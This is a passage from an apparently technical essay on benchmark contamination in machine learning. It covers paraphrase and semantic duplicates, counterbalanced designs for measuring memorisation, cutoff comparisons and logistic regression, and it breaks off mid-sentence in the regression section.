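A test item can be absent from the training data without being new to the model, because the training data may contain a paraphrase of it. A text search can find exact duplicates, which are seen items mislabelled as unseen, but paraphrases are harder to catch. For example, Lewis and colleagues examined the test question "who played pink in pink floyd the wall", and the training data contained "who played pink in the movie the wall". They checked 100 such pairs by hand, and 81 differed by only one or two words.

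In tests of word inflection, the overlap can be in the parts of an item. Such a test usually gives the model a lemma, which is the dictionary form of a word, and a set of grammatical features such as "past tense", and asks for the right form. Kodner, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Morphological Inflection*, illustrate this with a training set of two items, *see* in the present participle (*seeing*) and *sit* in the past tense (*sat*). All four of the following test items are absent from it:

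| Test item | Lemma in training data | Features in training data |
|---|---|---|
| *see*, past tense | yes | yes |
| *sit*, infinitive | yes | no |
| *eat*, past tense | no | yes |
| *run*, third person singular present | no | no |

Kodner and colleagues tested four systems on six languages. When they drew 400 training items at random, average accuracy was 70% on test items with familiar features and 34% on items with new ones. On average, about 80% of test items had familiar features, but this share varied across languages and random draws (standard deviation 19.5 points), so overall scores weren't really comparable. The share rose to 96% with 1,600 training items, so a higher score after training on more data could come partly from an easier mix of test items. Kodner and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each of the four kinds of overlap.

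Researchers disagree about how much a familiar lemma helps. Liu and Hulden (2021), in *Can a Transformer Pass the Wug Test?*, used competition data for six African languages in which every test lemma also appeared in the training data in another form. When they re-split the data so that no lemmas were shared, the standard neural model failed almost completely, even though the languages' inflections were very regular. Its accuracy improved dramatically when it was also trained to copy the uninflected test lemmas, so much of its difficulty was in reproducing an unfamiliar word rather than in choosing an ending. Goldman, Guriel and Tsarfaty (2022), in *(Un)solving Morphological Inflection*, also split the data by lemma, and accuracy fell by as much as 95 points for languages with little data and by about 10 points on average for languages with a lot. More recently, Payne and Kodner, in *Lemmas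 Matter, But Not Like That*, measured an average drop of only 11%. They found that the number of different lemmas in the training data affected accuracy much more on new lemmas than on familiar ones, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Overall accuracy can improve while weaknesses in generalisation remain. Payne and Kodner (2025), in *Some innate characteristics of neural network models of morphological inflection*, argue that these networks have become far more accurate over several decades but still struggle to generalise when the data contain only a few of each word's possible forms.

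### Soft contamination and shallow generalisation

Large language models train on so much text that examples closely related to test items are hard to avoid. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how common these examples are and how much they raise scores. They call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item, however different the wording, and they call training on such duplicates soft contamination. For instance, MBPP, a benchmark of short programming exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained another program for the same task with a different structure and different variable names.

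A search of the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish the data, covered a 1% random sample of the general text from the first stage of training and all the data from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. A program picked out the training examples closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model judged whether up to 100 candidates from each dataset were duplicates. Every exercise in the programming benchmark MBPP had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder benchmark. The filters that developers normally use to remove test items from training data missed nearly all of these duplicates, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

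With 100 candidates per item, even a low false-positive rate could produce a spurious duplicate. On 190 pairs the researchers labelled by hand, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. A stronger model then rechecked the pairs the judge had flagged. The MBPP result is in little doubt, because about 40% of the closest candidates were duplicates. The CodeForces figure is less certain. The judge also missed some real duplicates, and the search covered only a small part of the general text, so the true figures could well be higher.

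To measure the effect on scores, the team split three benchmarks into random halves, trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both. They also tested it on a related benchmark each time. Besides MBPP, they used MuSR, which contains reasoning problems in story form, and ZebraLogic, which contains logic puzzles. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

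| Benchmark and type of duplicate | Seen half | Held-out half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, semantic | +19.7 to +21.5 | +20.0 to +21.9 | 0.0 to +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, semantic | −8.9 to +2.3 | −8.5 to −0.1 | −0.8 to +0.6 |
| MBPP, exact | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, semantic | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

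The ranges cover different ways of writing the semantic duplicates. On MBPP, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the 2.4-point gain could easily be due to chance.

After training on exact duplicates, Olmo 3 got 87.9% on the seen half of MuSR and 87.3% on the held-out half. By the counterfactual definition, most of its correct answers on the seen half were generalised, since it did almost as well on items it hadn't trained on. But the two figures don't show that the model became much better at reasoning, and its accuracy on TrueDetective, a related benchmark of detective stories, did not improve. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the gains extend to other items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

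The evidence that the generalisation was shallow is weaker than the evidence for the gains. Olmo 3 scored about 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show a real improvement. The related benchmark for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. About half of the ZebraLogic test items had also been in Olmo 3's earlier training data by mistake, so many items in the "held-out" half weren't held out. The most informative comparison is between MBPP and HumanEval, which are both programming benchmarks. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP items raised accuracy on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the improvement carried over in that case.

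Training Olmo 3 on the texts closest to MuSR that weren't duplicates barely changed its accuracy, so similarity of topic doesn't explain the gains on MuSR. Olmo 3 may instead have learned how to work through a MuSR problem from the training answers, which included step-by-step reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. That would help equally on both halves.

The researchers also tested a more realistic rate of duplication. Based on their search, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP exercise. They applied this rate to MuSR by putting four semantic duplicates of each seen item into a set of 10,000 ordinary training examples. Compared with training on a clean set, this raised Olmo 3's final accuracy by 16.9 points on seen items and 11.4 points on held-out ones. Part of the held-out difference arose because the clean model's accuracy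 fell from 57.4% to 51.0% during the second half of training. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models also gained 10 to 11 points on held-out items. The rate is realistic for simple programming exercises, but the search found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, so these results don't show that any published MuSR score is too high.

A near-zero gap between accuracy on seen and held-out items does not show broad generalisation, because anything that raises both accuracies equally leaves the gap unchanged. If a researcher tested runs only on nouns ending in *-man*, training on a few of them would probably be enough for the runs to get the rest right. The gap would be close to zero, but the runs would still give *oxes* as the plural of *ox*.

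### Whether a correct held-out answer is a prediction

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, make a more radical argument. They claim that a correct answer on a held-out item from the training distribution isn't a true prediction at all. (Items come from the same distribution if the same process produced them, as when a computer splits one list of nouns at random.)

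The definitions of memorised and generalised predictions draw on a distinction in the philosophy of science. A theory accommodates a fact if someone constructed the theory to fit that fact, and predicts it otherwise. General relativity predicted that the Sun bends starlight, and the later confirmation would have been weaker evidence if Einstein had adjusted the theory to match the measurements. Training a neural network selects one set of parameters from all the possible ones, much as a scientist selects a theory. A correct output is therefore an accommodation if training selected the parameters to give that output for that input.

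Every correct answer on a held-out item seems to count as a prediction, since training never used the item. Pizzochero and Ratti reply that training selects for patterns, not individual inputs. A held-out item from the same distribution has the same patterns as the training items, so training did select the model to handle it. On this view, a run that never trained on *lamp* still accommodates *lamps*, because it trained on many other plurals in *-s*.

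They illustrate the argument with an image classifier they trained to detect breast cancer in tissue samples from one Dutch hospital. It gave a random cancerous image a higher cancer score than a random healthy one 98% of the time on held-out slides from the same hospital, and 94% of the time on slides from a second hospital, which prepares and stains its tissue differently. They count the correct answers on the second hospital's slides as partly accommodation and partly prediction, because the signs of cancer were familiar and the staining was not. A pure prediction would need an input with no familiar patterns, and a correct answer would then be luck.

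To place answers on this scale, they propose a prediction score:

S = (average distance from the item to its k nearest training items) / √2

The distances are between the network's internal representations of the images, and S runs from 0 for an item identical to its nearest training items to 1 for one as different as possible. With k = 10, the median score on the second hospital's slides was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for wrong ones, so the network failed more often on images whose representations were less similar to those of its training images. The paper reports similarly low scores for a large protein model, ESM-2, on proteins that entered a public database about five years after the model's training data ended. It concludes that most correct answers from such models are closer to accommodation than to prediction.

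Using the network's own representations makes low scores hard to interpret. Correct answers had almost the same median score at both hospitals, 0.10 with k = 1 and 0.18 or 0.19 with k = 1,000. The authors take this as evidence that the answers at the second hospital were mostly accommodation. But a network that has learned to ignore staining will represent the two hospitals' slides as similar because it generalises well. A low score could therefore reflect successful generalisation rather than an easy test.

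The claim that all correct answers within the training distribution are pure accommodations also seems too strong. A random half of a noun list can include *ox* as well as *lamp*, and the other half may contain no pattern that leads to *oxen*. The authors say that pure accommodation is an idealised limit, but individual items in a list with many exceptions can be far from that limit.

Pizzochero and Ratti's argument doesn't undermine the distinction between memorised and generalised predictions. If "accommodation" covers both *lamps* from a run that never trained on *lamp* and *oxen* from a run that trained on *ox*, it can't explain why the invented runs got 95% on seen nouns and 70% on held-out ones. An answer can depend on patterns in the training data without depending on one particular item, so the answer on *lamp* can be both generalised and accommodated. Pizzochero and Ratti are concerned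 with how strongly a correct output supports a scientific conclusion, and they don't ask machine learning researchers to stop calling outputs predictions.

Held-out tests can miss a model's reliance on features specific to one source of data. A classifier that relied on one hospital's staining could do very well on held-out slides from that hospital, so only slides from elsewhere would reveal the problem. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) gives a similar example from photographs. One classifier scored 93.6% on the original test set of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, and between 93.5% and 94.0% on five other random splits of the same collection. Accuracy dropped on a newly gathered test set by much more than it had varied between splits. The ordinary held-out test is therefore a good way to forecast accuracy on more items from the same source, but repeating it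 with new random splits won't reveal how accurate a model is on a different source.

### What to report instead

An evaluator should report accuracy on seen and held-out items separately, with the number of answers for each. They should also report results for individual items, either as a table of accuracy on each noun with and without training, or as a chart of how many nouns fall into each accuracy range.

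Researchers should also break down held-out accuracy by how similar the items are to the training data. Suppose that 1,500 of the 2,000 held-out answers in the noun example were for nouns that form their plural in the same way as a similar noun in the run's training data, and that 1,335 (89%) were correct. The other 500 were for nouns with no such match in the training data, and 65 (13%) were correct. These invented figures still give 1,400 correct answers overall, but a forecast of 70% would badly mislead a user with a list of unusual nouns.

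Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, show how much such a breakdown can reveal. They trained a language model on 64 programming problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate written solutions. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and training rewarded the ones that worked. The researchers compared the two at a point where the models did about equally well on the training problems, then tested them on problems at increasing distances. The figures are the proportions of attempts that succeeded:

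| Test problem | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training problem itself | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Same problem, in another programming language | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Same underlying task, with a new story | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Different problem, same type of algorithm | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Unrelated programming problem | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

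Supervised fine-tuning helped when only the programming language changed, but not when the problem had a new story. The gains from reinforcement learning shrank as problems became less like the training problems, but persisted even on unrelated ones. The less similar problems also had higher difficulty ratings, so results after training need to be compared with those from before it. The study used one model and 64 training problems, which is too little to establish that reinforcement learning always generalises further. It does show that two trained versions of a model can have nearly equal recall and still differ greatly on everything else.

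Test items released after a model's training cutoff can still closely resemble its training data. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested AlphaFold3 and three similar systems, which predict how a small molecule such as a drug fits into a protein. All 2,600 test structures came out after the systems' training cutoff, but about 75% of the molecules scored above 50 out of 100 for similarity to a training example, on a measure that combines the shape of the binding site with the position of the molecule. All four systems did much better on the more similar cases. The less similar cases don't seem to be inherently harder, because a physics-based program given the correct protein shape did about equally well at every level of similarity.

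The breakdown is useful only if the measure of distance captures the similarities that matter for the prediction. Škrinjar and colleagues found that a commonly used cut-off, which treats proteins as different if less than 40% of their sequence matches, separated many pairs that had the same binding site and way of binding. Spelling would have the opposite problem as a measure for nouns, because it would treat words as similar even when their plurals are formed differently. *Ox* differs from *fox* and *box* by one letter, but a model that relied on either of them would get the plural of *ox* wrong.

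## Assigning items to training so that exposure is not confused with difficulty

The seen-minus-held-out gap measures the effect of exposure only if the seen and held-out items are equally hard. If they aren't, the gap can be far too large, far too small, or even have the wrong sign. Suppose that in another invented experiment, training on a noun always helps:

| | Seen | Held out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
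| Easy nouns | 0.95 | 0.90 | +0.05 |
| Hard nouns | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| All nouns | 0.67 | 0.80 | −0.13 |

The last row results from the different proportions of easy nouns in the two sets. Only 20% of the seen nouns are easy, so accuracy on seen nouns is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67. The held-out set is 80% easy, so accuracy there is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80. Exposure raises accuracy on both kinds of noun but seems to lower it overall, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. This could easily happen if a researcher trained models on a textbook's list of irregular plurals and tested them on nouns from a newspaper.

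The opposite error is probably more common. If exposure had no effect, and accuracy was always 0.90 on easy nouns and 0.40 on hard ones, a seen set with 80% easy nouns would score 0.80 overall and a held-out set with 20% would score 0.50. The gap would be 30 percentage points with nothing memorised. This mistake is easy to make with large text collections because the words that appear more often in them are usually easier too. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hubble* that it is hard to tell whether an existing language model memorised a sentence because the sentence was simple or because the training data repeated it.

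Assigning nouns to training at random balances the known causes of difficulty and those that nobody has thought of. A researcher could instead sort the nouns into easy and hard ones and compare trained with untrained nouns within each group, but this works only if the sorting captures everything that makes a noun hard.

### Counterbalancing

Even a random half of the nouns can be easier than the other half. With 100 easy nouns, 100 hard ones and the accuracies in the table, chance differences in how many easy nouns each half contains would typically shift the gap in a single run by about 3 points.

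Counterbalancing separates exposure from difficulty by training some runs on each item and holding it out from others. *Ox* may be harder than *lamp*, but each noun is compared with itself, between the runs that trained on it and the runs that did not.

In the main invented experiment, each of the 20 runs draws its own random half of the 200 nouns, so the design is only roughly counterbalanced. About 35 nouns would be in the training data of exactly 10 runs, and about 8 would be in that of fewer than 6 or more than 14. The researcher could balance the design exactly by drawing ten random splits of the nouns and training one run on each half of each split. Every noun would then be in the training data of exactly 10 runs.

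The seen and held-out answers then cover the same nouns equally often, so a difference in difficulty can't produce a gap between them. With equal numbers of easy and hard nouns, the totals in the table would become 0.775 and 0.65. This gap of 12.5 points is the average of the effects on easy and hard nouns.

Each pair of runs should have a new split. If all the runs used the same split, *woman* and *policewoman* might always be in opposite halves, and no run would show what happens when both are left out of training.

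### Scoring every item from the same runs

Feldman and Zhang used random subsets to estimate counterfactual memorisation for every image in a large collection. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw *t* random subsets of the training data, each containing *m* of the *n* items.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. For each item, divide the models into those that trained on it and those that did not.
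4. Subtract the share of correct answers in the second group from the share in the first.

They set *m* to 70% of the data and trained 2,000 models for ImageNet, so each image was in the training data of about 1,400 models and missing from that of about 600. They trained 4,000 models for each of two collections of smaller images, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 categories) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

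Training on random subsets takes far fewer runs than the direct method, which leaves out one item at a time. The standard deviation of an accuracy estimated from *k* runs is proportional to 1/√*k*, so reducing it to σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs. In the direct method, the runs that leave out *lamp* all train on *ox*, so they can't be used to estimate accuracy without *ox*. Each of the *n* items therefore needs its own set of runs, for a total of about *n*/σ². With 50,000 images and a σ of 0.1, that is 5 million runs.

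With random subsets, each run leaves out 30% of the items at once. It counts as a run without the item for all of those, and as a run with the item for the other 70%. About 1/σ² runs are then enough to score every item, however many items there are. Feldman and Zhang prove that the expected squared error of each score is at most

1/(*pt*) + 1/((1 − *p*)*t*) + e^(−*pt*/16)/2

where *p* is the smaller of *m*/*n* and 1 − *m*/*n*. For ImageNet, *p* is 0.3 and *t* is 2,000, so the typical error is below 0.05. Twenty runs are far too few for this formula to guarantee anything useful. A direct calculation for a noun with ten runs on each side gives a standard error of up to 0.22. The invented experiment can therefore estimate the average gap over 200 nouns quite well, but it can't reliably say which nouns the runs memorised most.

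The scores describe models trained on 70% of the data. A larger *m* would bring the training sets closer to the full dataset but leave fewer runs without each item. Some runs also lack an item's close relatives, so the scores are probably a little higher than they would be with all the data.

Across these runs, about 32% of ImageNet images scored at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored at least 0.25, and two separate sets of 2,000 runs gave very similar scores.

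The same runs show how training on one image affects accuracy on another. In ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in which training on a memorised image raised accuracy on a test image of the same category by at least 15 percentage points. Across the collections, when the increase exceeded 40 points, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. A researcher could use this method to find items that should be held out together.

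Training thousands of networks still takes a lot of computation, so Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all the CIFAR-100 images, then retrained only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 images with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. They conclude that most of the memorisation happens before the last layer. The earlier layers had already trained on every image, so no image was held out from the whole network. A researcher would make the same mistake by holding nouns out of a language model's fine-tuning when its pretraining data had already included their plurals.

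### Two runs on complementary halves

Two runs are enough for a counterbalanced experiment if each trains on the half that the other leaves out. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, use such a pair to score how strongly a model has memorised a piece of text:

score = average over tokens of (log P_with − log P_without)

P_with is the probability of a token under the model that trained on the text, and P_without is its probability under the other model. Anything the models can learn from either half of the data raises both probabilities and cancels out in the score. The score, averaged over all possible splits and seeds, equals counterfactual memorisation for models trained on half the data, with performance measured by log-probability.

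A single pair is therefore right on average but noisy. If the measure is whether an answer is correct, one pair can only give a noun a score of −1, 0 or 1. With the invented accuracies from earlier, *ox* would score 1 and *lamp* would score 0, each nine times out of ten. The average over all the nouns is much more reliable than any single noun's score.

Averaging the effect of exposure over both halves of the nouns also cancels out any overall difference in quality between the two runs. If the first run were 5 points better on every noun, the estimated benefit of exposure would be 5 points too high for the nouns it was trained on and 5 points too low for the others.

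Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also separated exposure from how predictable an answer is. They made up files about job applicants, each with a "portal number" computed from six details in the file by a rule the file didn't state. They varied the rule from a small lookup table to a six-term formula and kept the files otherwise the same. With the easiest rule, the models learned to work out the number and had memorised almost nothing when they did best on validation data. With rules they failed to learn, the models linked the numbers to the applicants' names and identifiers instead.

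*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) uses complementary halves to measure how much exposure raises test scores. The experiment has 2,048 families of small programming tasks, half in SQL and half in Python. Each task shows an arbitrary key and four possible values for a missing part of the program. A private list determines which value belongs to which key, so programming skill doesn't help and a model that hasn't trained on the pairing can only guess.

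Singh trained adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a finished model. For each combination of model and programming language, one adapter trained on half of the families and a second on the other half, with 32 copies of each training record. Singh then tested the original model and both adapters on three versions of every task, 16 times each, for 589,824 answers in total. The results for the original wording were:

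| Model and language | Held out | Seen | Effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 2.78 to 3.66 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 5.71 to 8.68 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 9.85 to 11.47 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 2.97 to 5.56 |

Accuracy on held-out tasks was almost exactly the 25% expected from guessing, so the whole gain is due to memorisation. The experiment clearly shows that exposure raises scores, but it doesn't show how much of an ordinary test score is memorised, because models can answer many ordinary questions without exposure.

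The intervals are also narrower than they should be for a claim about the training procedure. Singh calculated them by resampling the task families, so they cover variation between tasks of the same kind but not between training seeds. Each half had only one adapter, and every adapter used the same seed. A second adapter might memorise noticeably more or less. Each adapter also learned 512 families at once, so the effect for one family may depend on the others.

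Comparing a contaminated model with a clean one is less informative than comparing two models trained on complementary halves of the items, because those two get the same amount of practice. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers ran one stage of training twice on 100 billion tokens, once with the test items they had found in the data and once without them. Scores on some benchmarks, including the reading comprehension tests DROP and SQuAD, were substantially lower without the test items. But the clean data had also lost more than 60,000 examples from DROP's training set. The developers acknowledge that the lower scores could mean either that the first model had memorised test answers or that the second had less practice with similar questions.

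### Estimating the effect within one training run

Pretraining a language model even twice can be too expensive. One alternative is to do a single run and randomly choose which test questions go into the training text. The same question can then no longer be compared with and without exposure, but with enough questions, the included and excluded ones should be about equally hard.

Wei and colleagues did this with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and varied the number of copies of each question. They also trained matching models without the inserted text. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks (PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA).

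Seen and held-out questions share the same run, so training on the seen ones can change accuracy on the held-out ones. The accuracy gap between the two groups then misses any benefit they share, as it did with Spiesberger and colleagues' story problems. Wei and colleagues could check for this using their matching models. Accuracy on held-out questions was mostly no better than without the insertions, apart from small gains on PopQA and in some HellaSwag tests, and it fell on WinoGrande. On WinoGrande, the gap would therefore overstate how much contamination improved the model.

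The inserted texts also included book passages and personal information, which could have affected how the models memorised the test questions. To check this, the team trained three smaller models, each with only one kind of inserted text, and they behaved like the model that had all three.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, need no inserted text at all. They use saved copies of a model from different points in its training, called checkpoints, and a method from economics known as difference-in-differences:

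effect = (seen after − seen before) − (held-out after − held-out before)

"Before" and "after" refer to checkpoints on either side of training on the seen items. Suppose a model gets 40% of hard nouns right just before training on them and 75% right just after. Over the same period, its accuracy on held-out, easier nouns rises from 60% to 70%. Comparing only the final accuracies gives an effect of 5 points. Difference-in-differences gives 35 − 10 = 25 points because it accounts for the hard nouns' lower starting accuracy.

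This relies on the parallel-trends assumption that, without training on the hard nouns, the run would have improved on them by the same 10 points as on the held-out nouns. The estimate would be wrong if the run was starting to learn a pattern that the hard nouns share, since it would then have improved faster on them even without training on them. The assumption also depends on the scale, because trends that are parallel in percentage points need not be parallel in log-odds. Still, this assumption is weaker than assuming that the two groups are equally hard. The method also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens, which is hard to dispute.

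Lesci and colleagues applied this to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured the log-probability of 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out texts at 96 points in training. Larger models memorised more and for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. By the end of the first pass through the data, the effect was no longer statistically significant for many groups of texts, and memorisation was strongest for the groups seen most recently.

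The method gives an average for each group of texts, so it can't show whether the model memorised a particular one. But it describes one specific model, whereas Feldman and Zhang's scores average over many runs of a training procedure. It requires checkpoints and a record of when the model trained on each text, and the developers of most commercial models don't release these.

### Released models with unknown training data

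Outsiders have to guess which items a commercial model has seen and find other items that are equally hard.

One approach is to compare a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) did this with forecasting questions, whose answers a model may have read if the event happened before its cutoff. Every model with enough pre-cutoff questions to compare was more accurate on them, by between 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Mini and 26 for Claude Sonnet. The ranking of the models on all 208 questions correlated at only 0.53 with their ranking on 94 clean ones. Some of the difference in ranking could be due to chance or to the choice of questions, since 46 of the clean questions were new additions.

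A cutoff comparison assumes that questions from the two periods are equally hard. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, give good reason to doubt this. They tested eight models with different cutoffs on 1,643 questions, which a language model wrote from mathematics and physics papers spanning 26 months. Accuracy averaged 2.19 points higher on questions from after the cutoff (95% interval 0.61 to 3.78). Exposure is unlikely to have made the models worse, so the later questions were probably easier. *Test of Time* suggests that a growing number of simple papers might explain this. A two-point drift is as large as some drops that other comparisons might attribute to contamination.

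The type of question also affected the result. When the team removed words from the abstracts of the same papers and asked models to fill them in, accuracy was mostly lower after the cutoff. It fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three of the models and by 0.7 to 2.3 points for three others. Earlier research had also found a clear drop after the cutoff on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. When the team had a language model reword those problems, the drop largely disappeared, although the same solutions still worked.

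Zhang and colleagues warn that the absence of a drop doesn't prove the absence of contamination. That is true if contamination means only that the paper was in the training data. But if training on a paper doesn't help a model answer a question about it, a correct answer isn't a memorised prediction. A cutoff comparison could then correctly show no effect of exposure, even though the source was in the training data.

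Models with different training cutoffs allow partial counterbalancing, since one model may have trained on a question that appeared too late for another. Comparing the two models on that question keeps its difficulty constant. But the newer model is probably better in general, so a researcher would also need questions older or newer than both cutoffs to estimate how much better it is.

Another option is to write a new test that closely resembles the old one. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. The new test, GSM1k, has about 1,000 problems. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), it was matched to GSM8K on how many people solve each problem, how many steps it takes and how large the answer is. The worst models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while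 the leading models of the time showed little or no gap.

This comparison assumes that the new problems are as hard for a model as the old ones. *Excess Separability* notes that a gap could also come from imperfect matching or from models adapting to the style of GSM8K without memorising its answers. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) found that a statistical test could distinguish the 50 public GSM1k problems from GSM8K problems to a small but significant extent, but this does not show that either set is harder.

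Two findings suggest that memorisation is at least part of the explanation. Models that gave higher probabilities to the text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.6. A harder test should also have lowered the scores of the leading models, unless they were already close to 100% on both.

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tried to measure memorisation without a second set of problems. They tested eight code-writing models on 19 benchmarks and changed each problem in small steps by rewording it or renaming the variables in its code. Their score, the "memorisation advantage", is the largest drop in performance from one step to the next. They assume that changing the wording causes a sudden drop if the model memorised the answer, but not if it generalised.

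Most models scored below 0.4 on most coding benchmarks, but StarCoder scored about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems. The paper lists APPS in StarCoder's training data, so the measure seems to have detected real exposure. It also lists the benchmark CodeContest, but StarCoder's score there didn't stand out in the same way.

Low scores are harder to interpret. All the models scored low on Defects4J (0.2 to 0.4) and CVEFixes (below 0.1), two benchmarks of software bugs and security flaws that many researchers suspect have leaked into training data. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have generalised, but they also say that training on many copies of a problem could make a memorised answer resistant to small changes. High scores are ambiguous too, because a model that understands a problem poorly may also fail when the wording changes.

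Singh's experiment casts more doubt on the assumption that memorised answers are fragile. All the gains came from memorisation, but they stayed almost the same, at 3.21 to 10.31 points, when the tasks were reworded. The reworded tasks kept the same keys, which may have been all the models needed to recall the answers. A code model might similarly recognise a famous problem from a few distinctive details and repeat a memorised solution even if the variables are renamed.

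## The regression: testing whether exposure changes the odds of a correct answer

Researchers who train their own models can hold items out at random and then test whether the gap between seen and held-out items is larger than chance would produce. The test needs a table with one row for every answer. In the invented experiment, a few of the rows might be:

| Run | Noun | Seen | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
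| 1 | *lamp* | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | *ox* | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | *genus* | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | *lamp* | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | *ox* | 1 | 1 |

The full table has 4,000 rows, 200 for each of the 20 runs. "Seen" is 1 if the run's training data included that noun and 0 if it didn't. "Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researcher can add columns for other factors that might affect the answer, such as how common the noun is in English or whether its plural is regular.

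### Why averaging first is a poor choice

A researcher could reduce this table to 40 numbers, two accuracies for each run, and compare them with an analysis of variance (ANOVA). An ANOVA compares the differences between group averages with the variation within the groups. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, long analysed right and wrong answers this way. Jaeger (2008) argued in *Categorical data analysis* that they should use logistic regression with random effects instead.

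One problem is that an ANOVA assumes about the same amount of variation in every group. If a run has a 95% chance of getting each of 100 seen nouns right, its accuracy typically varies by about 2.2 percentage points through luck alone, compared with 4.6 points if it has a 70% chance on each of 100 held-out nouns. An ANOVA also doesn't limit its estimates of accuracy to 100%. *Mirror symmetry and aging*, a study of visual perception, gives the example of an average accuracy of 90% with a confidence interval from 65% to 115%.

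Averages also don't show how many answers they summarise. If each run draws its nouns at random, one noun might be held out from 6 runs and another from 14. Three right answers out of 6 and seven out of 14 both give 50%, but the second is better evidence. *Analysis of categorical data from biological experiments with logistic regression* makes the same objection to reporting only the share of animals that were moving, because the total kept changing as some animals crawled out of view.

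Jaeger demonstrated the danger on data from Inbal Arnon's *Rethinking child difficulty*, a study of how well Hebrew-speaking children of about four and a half understand relative clauses. In English, "the nurse that is drawing the girl" contains a subject relative and "the nurse that the girl is drawing" an object relative, which children usually find harder. Arnon also varied whether the clause contained a full noun, like "the girl", or a pronoun, as in "the nurse that I am drawing". *Engaging the stats-for-psycholinguistics literature*, a replication of Jaeger's analysis with slightly different results, gives the accuracies for 696 answers from 24 children. The last two columns follow from them:

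| | Full noun | Pronoun | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject relative | 89.6% | 95.7% | 6.1 | 0.94 |
| Object relative | 68.9% | 84.3% | 15.4 | 0.89 |

In percentage points, pronouns seem to help much more with object relatives. When the effect of one factor depends on another, it is called an interaction. The ANOVA on each child's averages found a significant interaction, with a p-value of 0.005 (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect). Replacing each proportion with the arcsine of its square root, an older way of trying to even out the variation, only changed the p-value to 0.008. In a logistic regression with random effects for children and test items, the interaction was 0.07 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.55 and a p-value of 0.90.

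Jaeger concluded that the ANOVA's interaction was spurious. The standard errors of the four accuracies ranged from 1.5 to 3.6 points, and this unequal variation supports his conclusion. But pronouns did raise accuracy by more percentage points on object relatives than on subject relatives, so whether there is an interaction partly depends on the scale. The regression doesn't show that the interaction in log-odds is zero either, since with a standard error of 0.55 the effect could be about 1 in either direction.

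Any method would clearly show a gap of 25 points in the invented experiment. An ANOVA is more likely to give a misleading answer when a researcher asks whether exposure matters more for some nouns than for others, especially if accuracy on seen nouns is close to 100%.

### A first regression that ignores nouns and runs

The simplest logistic regression has exposure as its only factor. In the statistical language R, the command is:

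```
glm(correct ~ seen, family = binomial, data = answers)
```

The part before the `~` is the outcome, and the part after it lists the factors. For the invented data, the command gives the coefficient of 2.10 worked out earlier, which is an odds ratio of 8.1 (19/2.33). With a single yes-or-no factor, the standard error comes straight from the four counts:

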